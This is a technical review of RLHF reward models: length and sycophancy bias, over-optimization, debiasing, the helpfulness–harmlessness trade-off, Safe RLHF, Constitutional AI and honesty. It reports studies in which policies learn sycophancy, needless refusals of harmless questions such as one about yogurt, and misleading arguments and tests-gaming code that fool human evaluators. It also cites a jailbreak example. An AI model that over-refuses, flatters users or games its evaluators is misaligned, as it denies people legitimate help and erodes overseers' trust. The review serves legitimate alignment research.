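Recent reward models do better, but they still often favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the response that agreed with the suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Of two models built with the same Skywork training method, the one with 8 billion parameters preferred it in 24% of cases and the one with 0.6 billion in 43%. Size alone does not ensure a low rate, since the rate for another 8-billion-parameter model, from AllenAI, was 58%.

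The effect of this on a finished policy is less certain. During the reinforcement learning of Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased, including repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But that form decreased when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses. They also noted that the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning.

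Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up that last observation in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on each of three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after learning to imitate sample answers as they were at the end of training.

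This is good evidence that preference labels are not the main source of sycophancy in those three models. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with a reward model, because all three learned preferences through DPO or a similar method, which doesn't search for high-scoring responses. Some of the sample answers may also have come from models that had already been trained on preferences, in which case the labels would have had their effect at that earlier stage.

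### The over-optimization curve

A small bias in the scores may do little harm early in training but a lot later. To measure this, a developer would need people to judge responses throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

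The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of n responses, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

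Best-of-n sampling reaches a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so even a large increase in n adds little distance. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at a distance of 2, which is a divergence of 4 and takes about 150 responses per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take a divergence of 16, or about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still held at 60,000.

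Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, a higher score would always mean a higher expected gold score, though the gain would be smaller than it appeared. The relationship between the two scores must therefore change as the policy moves away from the starting model. For example, extra words often improve a short answer but make a very long one worse, and a reward model that has mostly seen short answers may keep rewarding extra length.

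Reward models that were larger or trained on more data reached higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data improved results, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, however, that the original study varied the amount of data without finding an explicit law for it. A larger policy gained less from training but reached its peak at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

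The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, and it belonged to the same family of networks as the models trained on its labels. It may have shared some of their biases, in which case the curves would understate the problem when humans do the judging.

DPO also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Adding a correction for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

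The split-data test described earlier doesn't need a gold model, because it looks for disagreement between reward models trained on separate halves of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust in this test, and that policies trained against small reward models eventually got low scores from a 52-billion-parameter one. But the test can't detect a bias that both halves share. In the invented dataset, reward models trained on either half would give length the same 0.85 points, so they would still agree as the policy padded its answers. When Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different points in training, quality improved, but by less than the scores predicted.

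### Balancing the data and adjusting the score

The most direct fix for length bias is to discard comparisons until longer and shorter responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this and also tried adding pairs in which a response to the prompt beats a response to an unrelated prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length: original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
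| Balanced | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Unrelated responses added | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy: original data | 61.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| Balanced | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Unrelated responses added | 62.5% | 72.6% | 80.0% |

After balancing for length, the WebGPT reward model was barely more accurate than chance, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On Stack Exchange, the balanced reward model was less accurate on test pairs but produced a better policy, whose answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and beat the standard policy's 57% of the time. On RLCD, where the correlation with length survived balancing, the policy beat the standard one only 44% of the time. The unrelated pairs did not reduce accuracy, but the policies trained with them beat the standard ones 49%, 58% and 44% of the time.

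A developer can instead subtract a penalty for length from the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with penalties of up to 8 points per 100 tokens. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA also fell, from 56% to 41%, and the model expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Neither accuracy nor expressed confidence had changed without the penalty. A policy trained with a length penalty may stop hedging because hedges add words.

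Length also correlates with agreement. The same paper examined 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophancy, though the trained Llama model showed no clear increase in it.

More refined corrections estimate how much of the score is due to length. One published method fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues tested it on five reward models, the average correlation between score and length across all prompts fell from 0.32 to 0.04 in absolute value. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer models penalized length after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Only differences within a prompt affect training, so the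 lower correlation across all prompts does not show that the correction reduces length bias in training.

Fein and colleagues subtract the average embedding of concise correct answers from that of padded ones, then remove the resulting direction from every embedding before the reward model computes a score. In best-of-64 sampling, this reduced the average within-prompt correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved length-controlled win rates for four of the five reward models. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method failed on sycophancy because removing the direction for agreement also made the reward models less likely to favor answers that agreed with users who were right.

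### Matched pairs and fresh labels

Another approach adds comparisons that separate quality from the features mistaken for it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, rewrote the rejected response to include it, and kept the original winner. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training against those features overcorrected the models.

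Moya and colleagues use ties, which don't train the network to penalize anything. To make a tie, they change only the style of a response, pair the new version with the original, and pick the winner at random. Adding 1,000 such pairs, equal in accuracy but different in length, to the invented dataset would reduce the value of length from 0.85 to about 0.32 points, and the value of looking accurate only from 1.39 to 1.34.

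A tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest score gaps, and report that these reduce the bias about as much as a larger random selection. The method requires changing the style without changing the substance, which is easier for length or layout than for agreement. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that random ties shrink the original bias without removing it. It instead labels the ties in the direction that should cancel the bias, which works only if the developer estimates the bias correctly.

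Ensembles, which combine several reward models, can catch errors that differ between models. They offer little protection against a bias that all the models share, for the same reason that the split-data test misses it. Fein and colleagues note that ensembles regularize scores in general but can't remove a chosen feature.

Training the reward model on new comparisons of the current policy's responses exposes it to what the policy has learned to exploit. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies that Bai and colleagues retrained this way, and a comparison with the amount of data held fixed supported the result. But labels become harder to predict as the responses improve. The final reward model predicted 74% of labels on responses from the earliest models and 67% on those from the latest policies. New labels also can't correct the annotators' own biases. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning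 via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) finds that length bias persists through repeated rounds of DPO, and that a length penalty reduced it less than a method designed to keep the mix of preferred features stable between rounds.

Choosing among these repairs is difficult because few studies check for side effects. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias and found that none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved to another feature. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the true quality of every response is known, because the outcome depends on what the policy learns to write. They advise optimizing against the repaired reward model from at least two different starting models, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy in the new responses, although this would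 miss a bias that had moved to a feature nobody measured.

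## Helpfulness and harmlessness in one score

A chatbot asked for help getting into a neighbor's Wi-Fi network can give instructions or refuse. Annotators asked which response is more helpful will mostly choose the instructions, while those asked which is less harmful will choose the refusal. If a developer pools both kinds of label, the reward model is trained on opposite labels for similar pairs. The question each annotator answered becomes hidden context, which affects the labels but isn't part of the model's input.

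Suppose 60% of the comparisons on such requests come from annotators judging helpfulness and 40% from annotators judging harm. If the network can't distinguish the two groups, the best-fitting score gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, in favor of the instructions. With the shares reversed, the gap is the same size but favors the refusal. The balance between helpfulness and harm therefore depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect, not on anyone's decision about how much each should count.

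In HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from different conversations, so the prompt usually indicates which of the two the annotator was judging. Bai and colleagues suspect that their reward models in effect classify the prompt first and then score the response by the matching standard.

### Training on one goal or on both

To see how the two goals interact, they trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness comparisons to all red-teaming comparisons in steps of 10%, with the total fixed at about 42,000. Models trained on only one kind did far worse than chance on the other. A reward model that had learned nothing would be right half the time, so these models had learned something reliably wrong for the other goal. For example, a model trained only on helpfulness labels rewards compliance, which is usually the wrong choice in red-teaming.

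Training on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons worked for both goals, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They think larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Adding comparisons of summaries to the mixture did not lower accuracy on either task, so combining datasets was not a problem in itself.

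Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful responses from policies trained only for helpfulness than from policies trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, which were still very helpful.

### How refusing became the safest answer

Before that result, many of the project's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts were in the upper tail of the scores for the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the normal range.

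Harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness because the policy can earn a high score on a red-teaming prompt by replying "I can't answer that." To do this, it only has to recognize the request as harmful, whereas giving a helpful answer takes knowledge and skill.

The red-teaming labels made this worse. Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so after the first turn the data contained few good replies to harmful requests. The labels could teach the reward model to give harmful content a lower score, but a flat refusal contains no harmful content. To learn that an explanation is better than a flat refusal, the model would have needed pairs in which annotators saw both and chose the explanation. Bai and colleagues called the missing behavior "hostage negotiation", in which the assistant explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of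 it.

The researchers partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts when training the policy. This changes how often the policy is trained on each skill, but it doesn't improve the reward model's ability to recognize good refusals. They advised others to ask workers for the better response instead. However, in early versions of the task, workers who had to provoke harm and also pick the least harmful response sometimes got confused and made labeling errors.

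A reward model trained on this data can still teach needless refusal. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained policies against separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models, each fitted to one half of HH-RLHF. When harmlessness carried most of the weight, the policies refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while another harmlessness model that wasn't used to train the policies penalized them. Both reward models used in training were based on GPT-2 large, a small model from 2019, so a larger model might have been better at distinguishing harmless questions from dangerous ones.

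Lee and colleagues also measured how often their two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. On HH-RLHF prompts, the rankings matched only 26% of the time, while unrelated scores would match 50% of the time. Some of this mismatch reflects a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but a harmlessness model that rewards refusing the yogurt question will rank responses differently from a helpfulness model even when the goals don't conflict. In *BeaverTails*, where annotators judged both qualities of the same responses, helpfulness scores had no significant correlation with whether a response was labeled safe. The two measurements are not directly comparable, but together they suggest that part of the apparent conflict comes from how the labels were collected.

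Over-refusal is easy to miss on a test that contains only dangerous requests, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *RewardBench* (2024) therefore includes two sets of prompts from XSTest, a collection designed to catch exaggerated caution. In 250 pairs, the prompt only sounds dangerous, like a question about killing a computer process, and the refusal is the rejected response. In another 154 pairs, the request is unsafe and the refusal is the chosen response. A reward model that always prefers refusals gets all 250 pairs in the first set wrong.

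### Requests in disguise

If a reward model relies on the prompt to determine which standard applies, it can score responses wrongly when a harmful request looks like an ordinary one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. One example is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. They paired each prompt with one safe response and one harmful one, then counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

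| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, scored by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both, separate probabilities | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, scored by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model scores between the helpfulness model and the harmlessness model on both measures. One would expect this from a method that ranks responses by their average wins across hidden contexts, since a harmful response can win on average if it is helpful enough. The harmlessness model scored at chance level on helpfulness here, while the one in the experiment by Bai and colleagues scored far below chance, but the two teams used different models.

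The models in the last four rows use distributional preference learning, which detected the pooled questions without information about them. In the version that predicts a mean and a spread, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels alone, and 53% when it was trained on both.

The cautious rule scores each response at the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean if the distribution is normal. If the harmful article has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, its cautious score is −2.66. A refusal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 scores −1.33, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

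Both distributional models did worse than the ordinary combined model until Siththaranjan and colleagues applied this rule. With it, the better one chose the harmful response about half as often as the ordinary combined model and was 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The developer sets the trade-off by choosing the percentile. However, the researchers did not train a policy, and they measured helpfulness by accuracy on ordinary comparisons. A low percentile penalizes any answer on which the labels conflict, which could include good answers to questions that only sound dangerous.

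### Two scores instead of one

A developer who knows which question each label answers can train two reward models and decide afterwards how to combine them. Meta mixed separate reward models for Llama 2 by a hand-made rule. The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

total = w · harmlessness + (1 − w) · helpfulness

The weight w makes the trade-off explicit, and the trade-off no longer depends on the number of labels of each kind. But the same value of w applies to every request unless the developer trains a separate policy for each value.

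Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt instead, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, they vary the weights and focus on those for which the current policy performs worst. This produced a single 7-billion-parameter model in about 9 GPU-hours, compared with about 102 for training eleven separate policies. When they asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model listed several if all the weight was on helpfulness. It added advice about local laws and licenses when the weights were equal, and declined to answer when all the weight was on harmlessness.

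Here the user sets the trade-off, which suits a hunter who finds the default too cautious. But someone who wants dangerous help can also ask for 0% harmlessness, so a provider would probably want to fix the weight or limit its range. On BeaverTails prompts, the method gave better combinations of the two scores than the alternatives the researchers tried. But this project also produced the policies that refused the yogurt question. Adjusting the balance between separate scores doesn't correct a harmlessness score that rewards needless refusals.

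### A limit on average harm

*Safe RLHF* treats harm as a limit to respect, not as a quality to trade against helpfulness at a fixed rate. It trains a reward model r on helpfulness labels and a cost model c on harm labels, then looks for the policy that satisfies

maximize average r(x, y), subject to average c(x, y) ≤ d

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept.

Comparisons alone cannot support such a limit. As explained earlier, they leave open a constant for each prompt, so a cost of 2 might mean anything. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss, which for one comparison is

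−log σ(c(more harmful) − c(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁c₁) − log σ(s₂c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two responses, and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe on every prompt. A response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss if annotators labeled it unsafe and 2.13 if they labeled it safe.

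To enforce the limit, the method uses a Lagrangian, a standard way of turning a constraint into a penalty. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the policy maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d)

while the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also handle images, uses the update

log λ(new) = log λ(old) + α · λ(old) · J

where α is a step size and J is a moving average of the cost, measured from the limit. If λ is 1, α is 0.1 and average cost is 2 points too high, λ rises to 1.22. If average cost is 2 points below the limit, λ falls to 0.82. The logarithm keeps λ positive.

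Suppose the Wi-Fi instructions have a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of −1 and a cost of −2. Ignoring d, which is the same for both, the instructions score 2.5 and the refusal scores 0 when λ is 0.5. When λ is 1, they tie. When λ is 2, the instructions score −2 and the refusal scores 3. The method still uses a weighted sum at any moment, but the weight rises until the policy meets the limit.

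If an answer to the yogurt question and a refusal both have a cost of −2, and their rewards are again 4 and −1, the answer scores higher at every λ. If the cost model wrongly gives the refusal a cost of −4, the refusal scores higher once λ exceeds 2.5. Needless refusals then also lower the average cost, so the language model can give harmful answers to other prompts and still stay under the limit.

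A policy can also meet a limit on average cost while giving some responses with very high costs. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of costs instead. Their method sorts the costs of the policy's responses and of the starting model's responses, and rewards the policy for having a lower cost than the starting model at each rank. A developer can give more weight to the highest-cost responses, which might suit a medical chatbot.

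They tested seven weightings on a model with 3 billion parameters. The starting model's responses were safe 55% of the time, and Safe RLHF raised this to 93%. The new variants ranged from 88% to 97%. The safest variant counted only the responses scored as most harmful, and the reward model rated its answers less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Some other variants reached about 96% with helpfulness similar to Safe RLHF's.

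The cost model used to train these policies also scored them, which favors any policy that has learned to exploit it. A better check used HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts from outside the training data, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Safe RLHF's response was less harmful than the starting model's in 68.1% of cases and more harmful in 11.5%. The variant that did best on safety had only a small advantage over Safe RLHF, winning 28.6% of comparisons, losing 24.9% and tying the rest.

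None of these tests measured over-refusal directly. The helpfulness comparisons used BeaverTails prompts, which Lee and colleagues describe as genuinely harmful, so refusing harmless questions too would hardly have lowered a policy's results.

In Safe RLHF, the developer sets the limit d, annotators decide what counts as safe, and the algorithm determines how to weight the two goals against each other. A developer who wants a different balance normally has to retrain the policy. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by leaving the policy unchanged and applying the trade-off during text generation. It also describes other successors to Safe RLHF, including a version of DPO with a safety constraint and a method that requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit.

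### Written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) returned to a single score but changed the source of the harmlessness labels. They first had a model trained only for helpfulness respond to harmful prompts, criticize its responses and rewrite them. In their example, the model first recommends an app for hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi, then, after the critique, advises against the hacking because it invades the neighbor's privacy. They then trained a language model on such revisions and used it as the starting policy.

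The starting policy then wrote pairs of responses to harmful prompts, and another language model judged which was better according to one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. Under one principle, the better response is the one that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these AI-labeled comparisons with about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one reward model on all of them.

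The AI labels were the probabilities that the judging model gave to each option. Training the reward model on these probabilities worked much better than training it on binary labels. When the judging model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the policies learned to give more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped, although it also capped the difference in reward score between the two responses in any pair at 0.41.

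Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both goals. The researchers also describe the new policies as "virtually never evasive" on red-teaming prompts. These policies explained their objections instead of giving a stock refusal, which policies trained on the original harmlessness labels had not learned to do.

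The workers who judged the finished policies were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The workers who had supplied the human training labels had no such instruction, and the researchers think those earlier labels rewarded evasiveness. Human labels collected under the new instruction might have produced much of the same improvement, so the comparison does not show that AI labels are better than human ones.

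Over-training also made some policies too harsh, and some added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the researchers judged this by reading samples. Their results concern harmful prompts, so they provide little evidence about how often the policies refused harmless ones.

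In this approach, whoever writes the principles sets much of the trade-off. Outsiders can read and criticize 16 principles more easily than tens of thousands of labels. But how the principles apply in each case depends on the judging model, and the proportions of the two kinds of data still affect the single score. The researchers called their own choice of principles ad hoc and thought a wider group should develop them in the future.

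### Rules for each kind of request

A general principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge to decide whether a refusal is appropriate. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) makes that decision in advance by sorting prompts into three classes, which call for compliance, a hard refusal or a soft refusal. A hard refusal is short and direct, while a soft refusal is more sympathetic and suits a user who mentions self-harm. A language model then checks the response against a list of specific statements, and the results determine how close the response is to the ideal for that class of prompt.

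Under such rules, refusing the yogurt question is an error. The rules can also score one refusal below another, for example because it lectures the user, whereas a label for the less harmful response counts any refusal as a success. The developer sets the trade-off by writing the rules and assigning prompts to classes, and can change it without collecting new comparisons.

The evaluation tested for both over-refusal and unsafe answers. Its internal test had 588 prompts that called for compliance, 565 for hard refusals and 185 for soft refusals. The grader for this test used the same statements as the reward, so a policy could do well by satisfying their wording. The researchers therefore also measured over-refusal on XSTest, using that test's standard grading prompt, and checked for unsafe answers on real conversations with two independent safety tools. People also judged the responses without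 knowing which model had written them. The approach depends on sorting prompts correctly, and a disguised request can cause errors in that step, as it did in the combined reward model.

### A policy the deployer can edit

Companies that use the same language model may need different rules. A film studio may want violent scenes that a language school would not. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) give the reward model a written safety policy along with the conversation, so the scoring criterion is part of the input instead of hidden context. The reward model returns a score between 0 and 1 for how well the last response complies with that policy.

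Part of the training compares the same response under two versions of a rule, one stricter than the other. A language model writes the versions, and the reward model learns to score the response higher under the more lenient one. Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if they had strong statistical evidence that the stricter version catches at least 95% of what the lenient one catches. They checked 100 of the pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85 of them.

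The reward model responds much more to an explicit permission than to the deletion of a rule. Under a strict policy, it flagged 84.3% of responses that broke a particular rule. Deleting the rule lowered this by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a rule that allowed the content lowered it by 70.8 points. If a deployer only deletes a prohibition, the model may therefore still flag most of the responses it prohibited.

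Jiang and colleagues compared five models on two tests of over-refusal, XSTest and OR-Bench, and the configurable model did best on both. In both tests, they had the models classify the word "Sure" followed by the prompt. The results therefore show how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, not how often a policy trained on its scores would refuse.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for each of five settings, including a film producer, a game developer and a public prosecutor. The reward was the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, so an answer with a safety score near zero gets almost no reward, however helpful it is. The table shows averages over the five settings for their main reinforcement learning method. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier, and Llama 3.1 is the general model that the configurable one is based on.

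| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model did better than Llama Guard 3 on both goals. Compared with Llama 3.1, it produced policies that were more helpful in all five settings but scored 0.06 to 0.15 lower on safety. Jiang and colleagues interpret the difference as less over-refusal. That is plausible, since some of the Llama 3.1 policies had drifted toward refusing. But refusing a harmless question should not have raised the safety score, so at least part of the gain in helpfulness came with more violations of the safety policy.

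The combined measure counts that exchange as an improvement. A language school might agree, but a public prosecutor might not. Editing the written policy would not resolve the disagreement, because the policy defines a violation but does not specify how much helpfulness would justify one. The developer sets that rate by choosing how to combine the two scores. Jiang and colleagues also did not test whether a model can learn to follow the wording of its rules while giving users what the rules were meant to prevent.

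## Honesty and stated confidence

An annotator may not be able to tell from a response alone whether it is honest, because that requires knowing both the facts and what the model had worked out before it answered. Refusals are easier to identify because they are usually clear from the text.

### Truth, belief and confidence

Suppose a chatbot says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. This is an honest mistake if everything the model has learned about Australia points to Sydney. It is closer to a lie if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra but says Sydney because the user seems to expect it, a behavior called sycophancy.

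Confidence calibration is a property of many answers taken together. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches "I'm 60% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, even though users can't tell which answers are wrong.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) calls honesty an overloaded term because a model may need to recognize either that it lacks knowledge or that the question doesn't give enough information for anyone to answer it. Many tests mix these two cases. An example of the second is being told only that Ann is older than Bob, then being asked whether she is older or younger than Carl.

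A model's belief is the hardest part of honesty to measure. Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to do it in 2022, but researchers have since tried linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers as input. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. Some of their rewards taught the model to say that the conclusion followed even when it didn't. On the easier puzzles, a probe fitted before this training could still recover the right answer from the model's internal numbers afterwards.

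### What an annotator can check

Workers often preferred dead links, although Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful". A dead link is about the easiest false claim to expose, since the worker only has to click it. If the worker doesn't click, the label reflects only how the link looked. The same limit applies to the users described earlier who picked the answer with the most errors.

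The labels did carry some information about truth. In larger models, RLHF on these labels improved scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The reward model also chose the better response in 86% of cases on the HHH evaluation, a set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another team had reported an average human score of 75% on this evaluation.

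But in three of those comparisons the reward model was confidently wrong, and all three were failures of honesty. In each, one response admitted ignorance while the other was thorough, well written and subtly misleading. The worst case was a question about how US presidential elections work. The better response apologized for not knowing and suggested a web search. The worse one claimed to have done such a search, then said that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 votes. In fact there are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270 votes to win.

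People had written these misleading responses, whereas the reward model had learned only from text written by language models. Bai and colleagues think this may be why it did so badly. Three cases are also too few to show much about how often such errors occur. But they are consistent with how workers chose the labels, because a worker who doesn't know the number of electors would probably find the long answer more helpful and no less honest.

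### Why labels can favor full confidence

Imagine that a model words the same answer in two ways, one fully confident and one hedged. The answer is right with probability p. If it is wrong, the annotator notices with probability d. The annotator picks the hedged wording after noticing an error and the confident wording otherwise. The confident wording then wins with probability

p + (1 − p)(1 − d)

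The confident wording loses only when the answer is wrong and the annotator notices. If 60% of answers are correct (p = 0.6) and the annotator catches every error (d = 1), the annotator chooses the confident wording 60% of the time. If 30% are correct (p = 0.3) and the annotator catches half of the errors (d = 0.5), this rises to 65%, although most of the answers are wrong. An annotator who misses at least half of all errors will choose the confident wording at least half the time, however bad the answers are.

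A reward model that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can score them only on their wording. It learns to always score the confident wording higher, by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, in the first case and by 0.62 points in the second. If β is 0.1 and the starting model used both wordings equally often, the ideal policy would use the confident wording about 58 times as often as the hedged one in the first case and about 490 times as often in the second. In the first case, the policy learns to sound certain about answers that are wrong 40% of the time, even though the annotator made no mistakes and didn't dislike hedging.

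Weather forecasters have long used a different kind of score. The Brier score, from 1950, compares the stated confidence q with the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the squared difference, and its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the penalty is smallest when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, a model that states 100% confidence has an average penalty of 0.40, one that states 50% has 0.25, and one that states 60% has 0.24. A score that is best, on average, for an accurate statement of confidence is called a proper scoring rule. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome instead of its square, the average penalty would be 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so exaggerating would lower the model's penalty.

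### More convincing, but not more correct

Training can change the share of errors that annotators catch, because it changes the answers they judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People judged the answers and programs without knowing whether they came from before or after RLHF. They had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

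| | Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. In the formula above, d fell from 59% to 35% in the first column. After RLHF, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. The programming model's reward depended only on whether a program passed the problem's two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. Its faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One faulty program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while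 the program the model had written before RLHF passed 58.3%.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and cast doubt on the question-answering results. During training, the code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the questions were no longer answerable. The reward models received no passages, so they could only score how plausible an argument sounded. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

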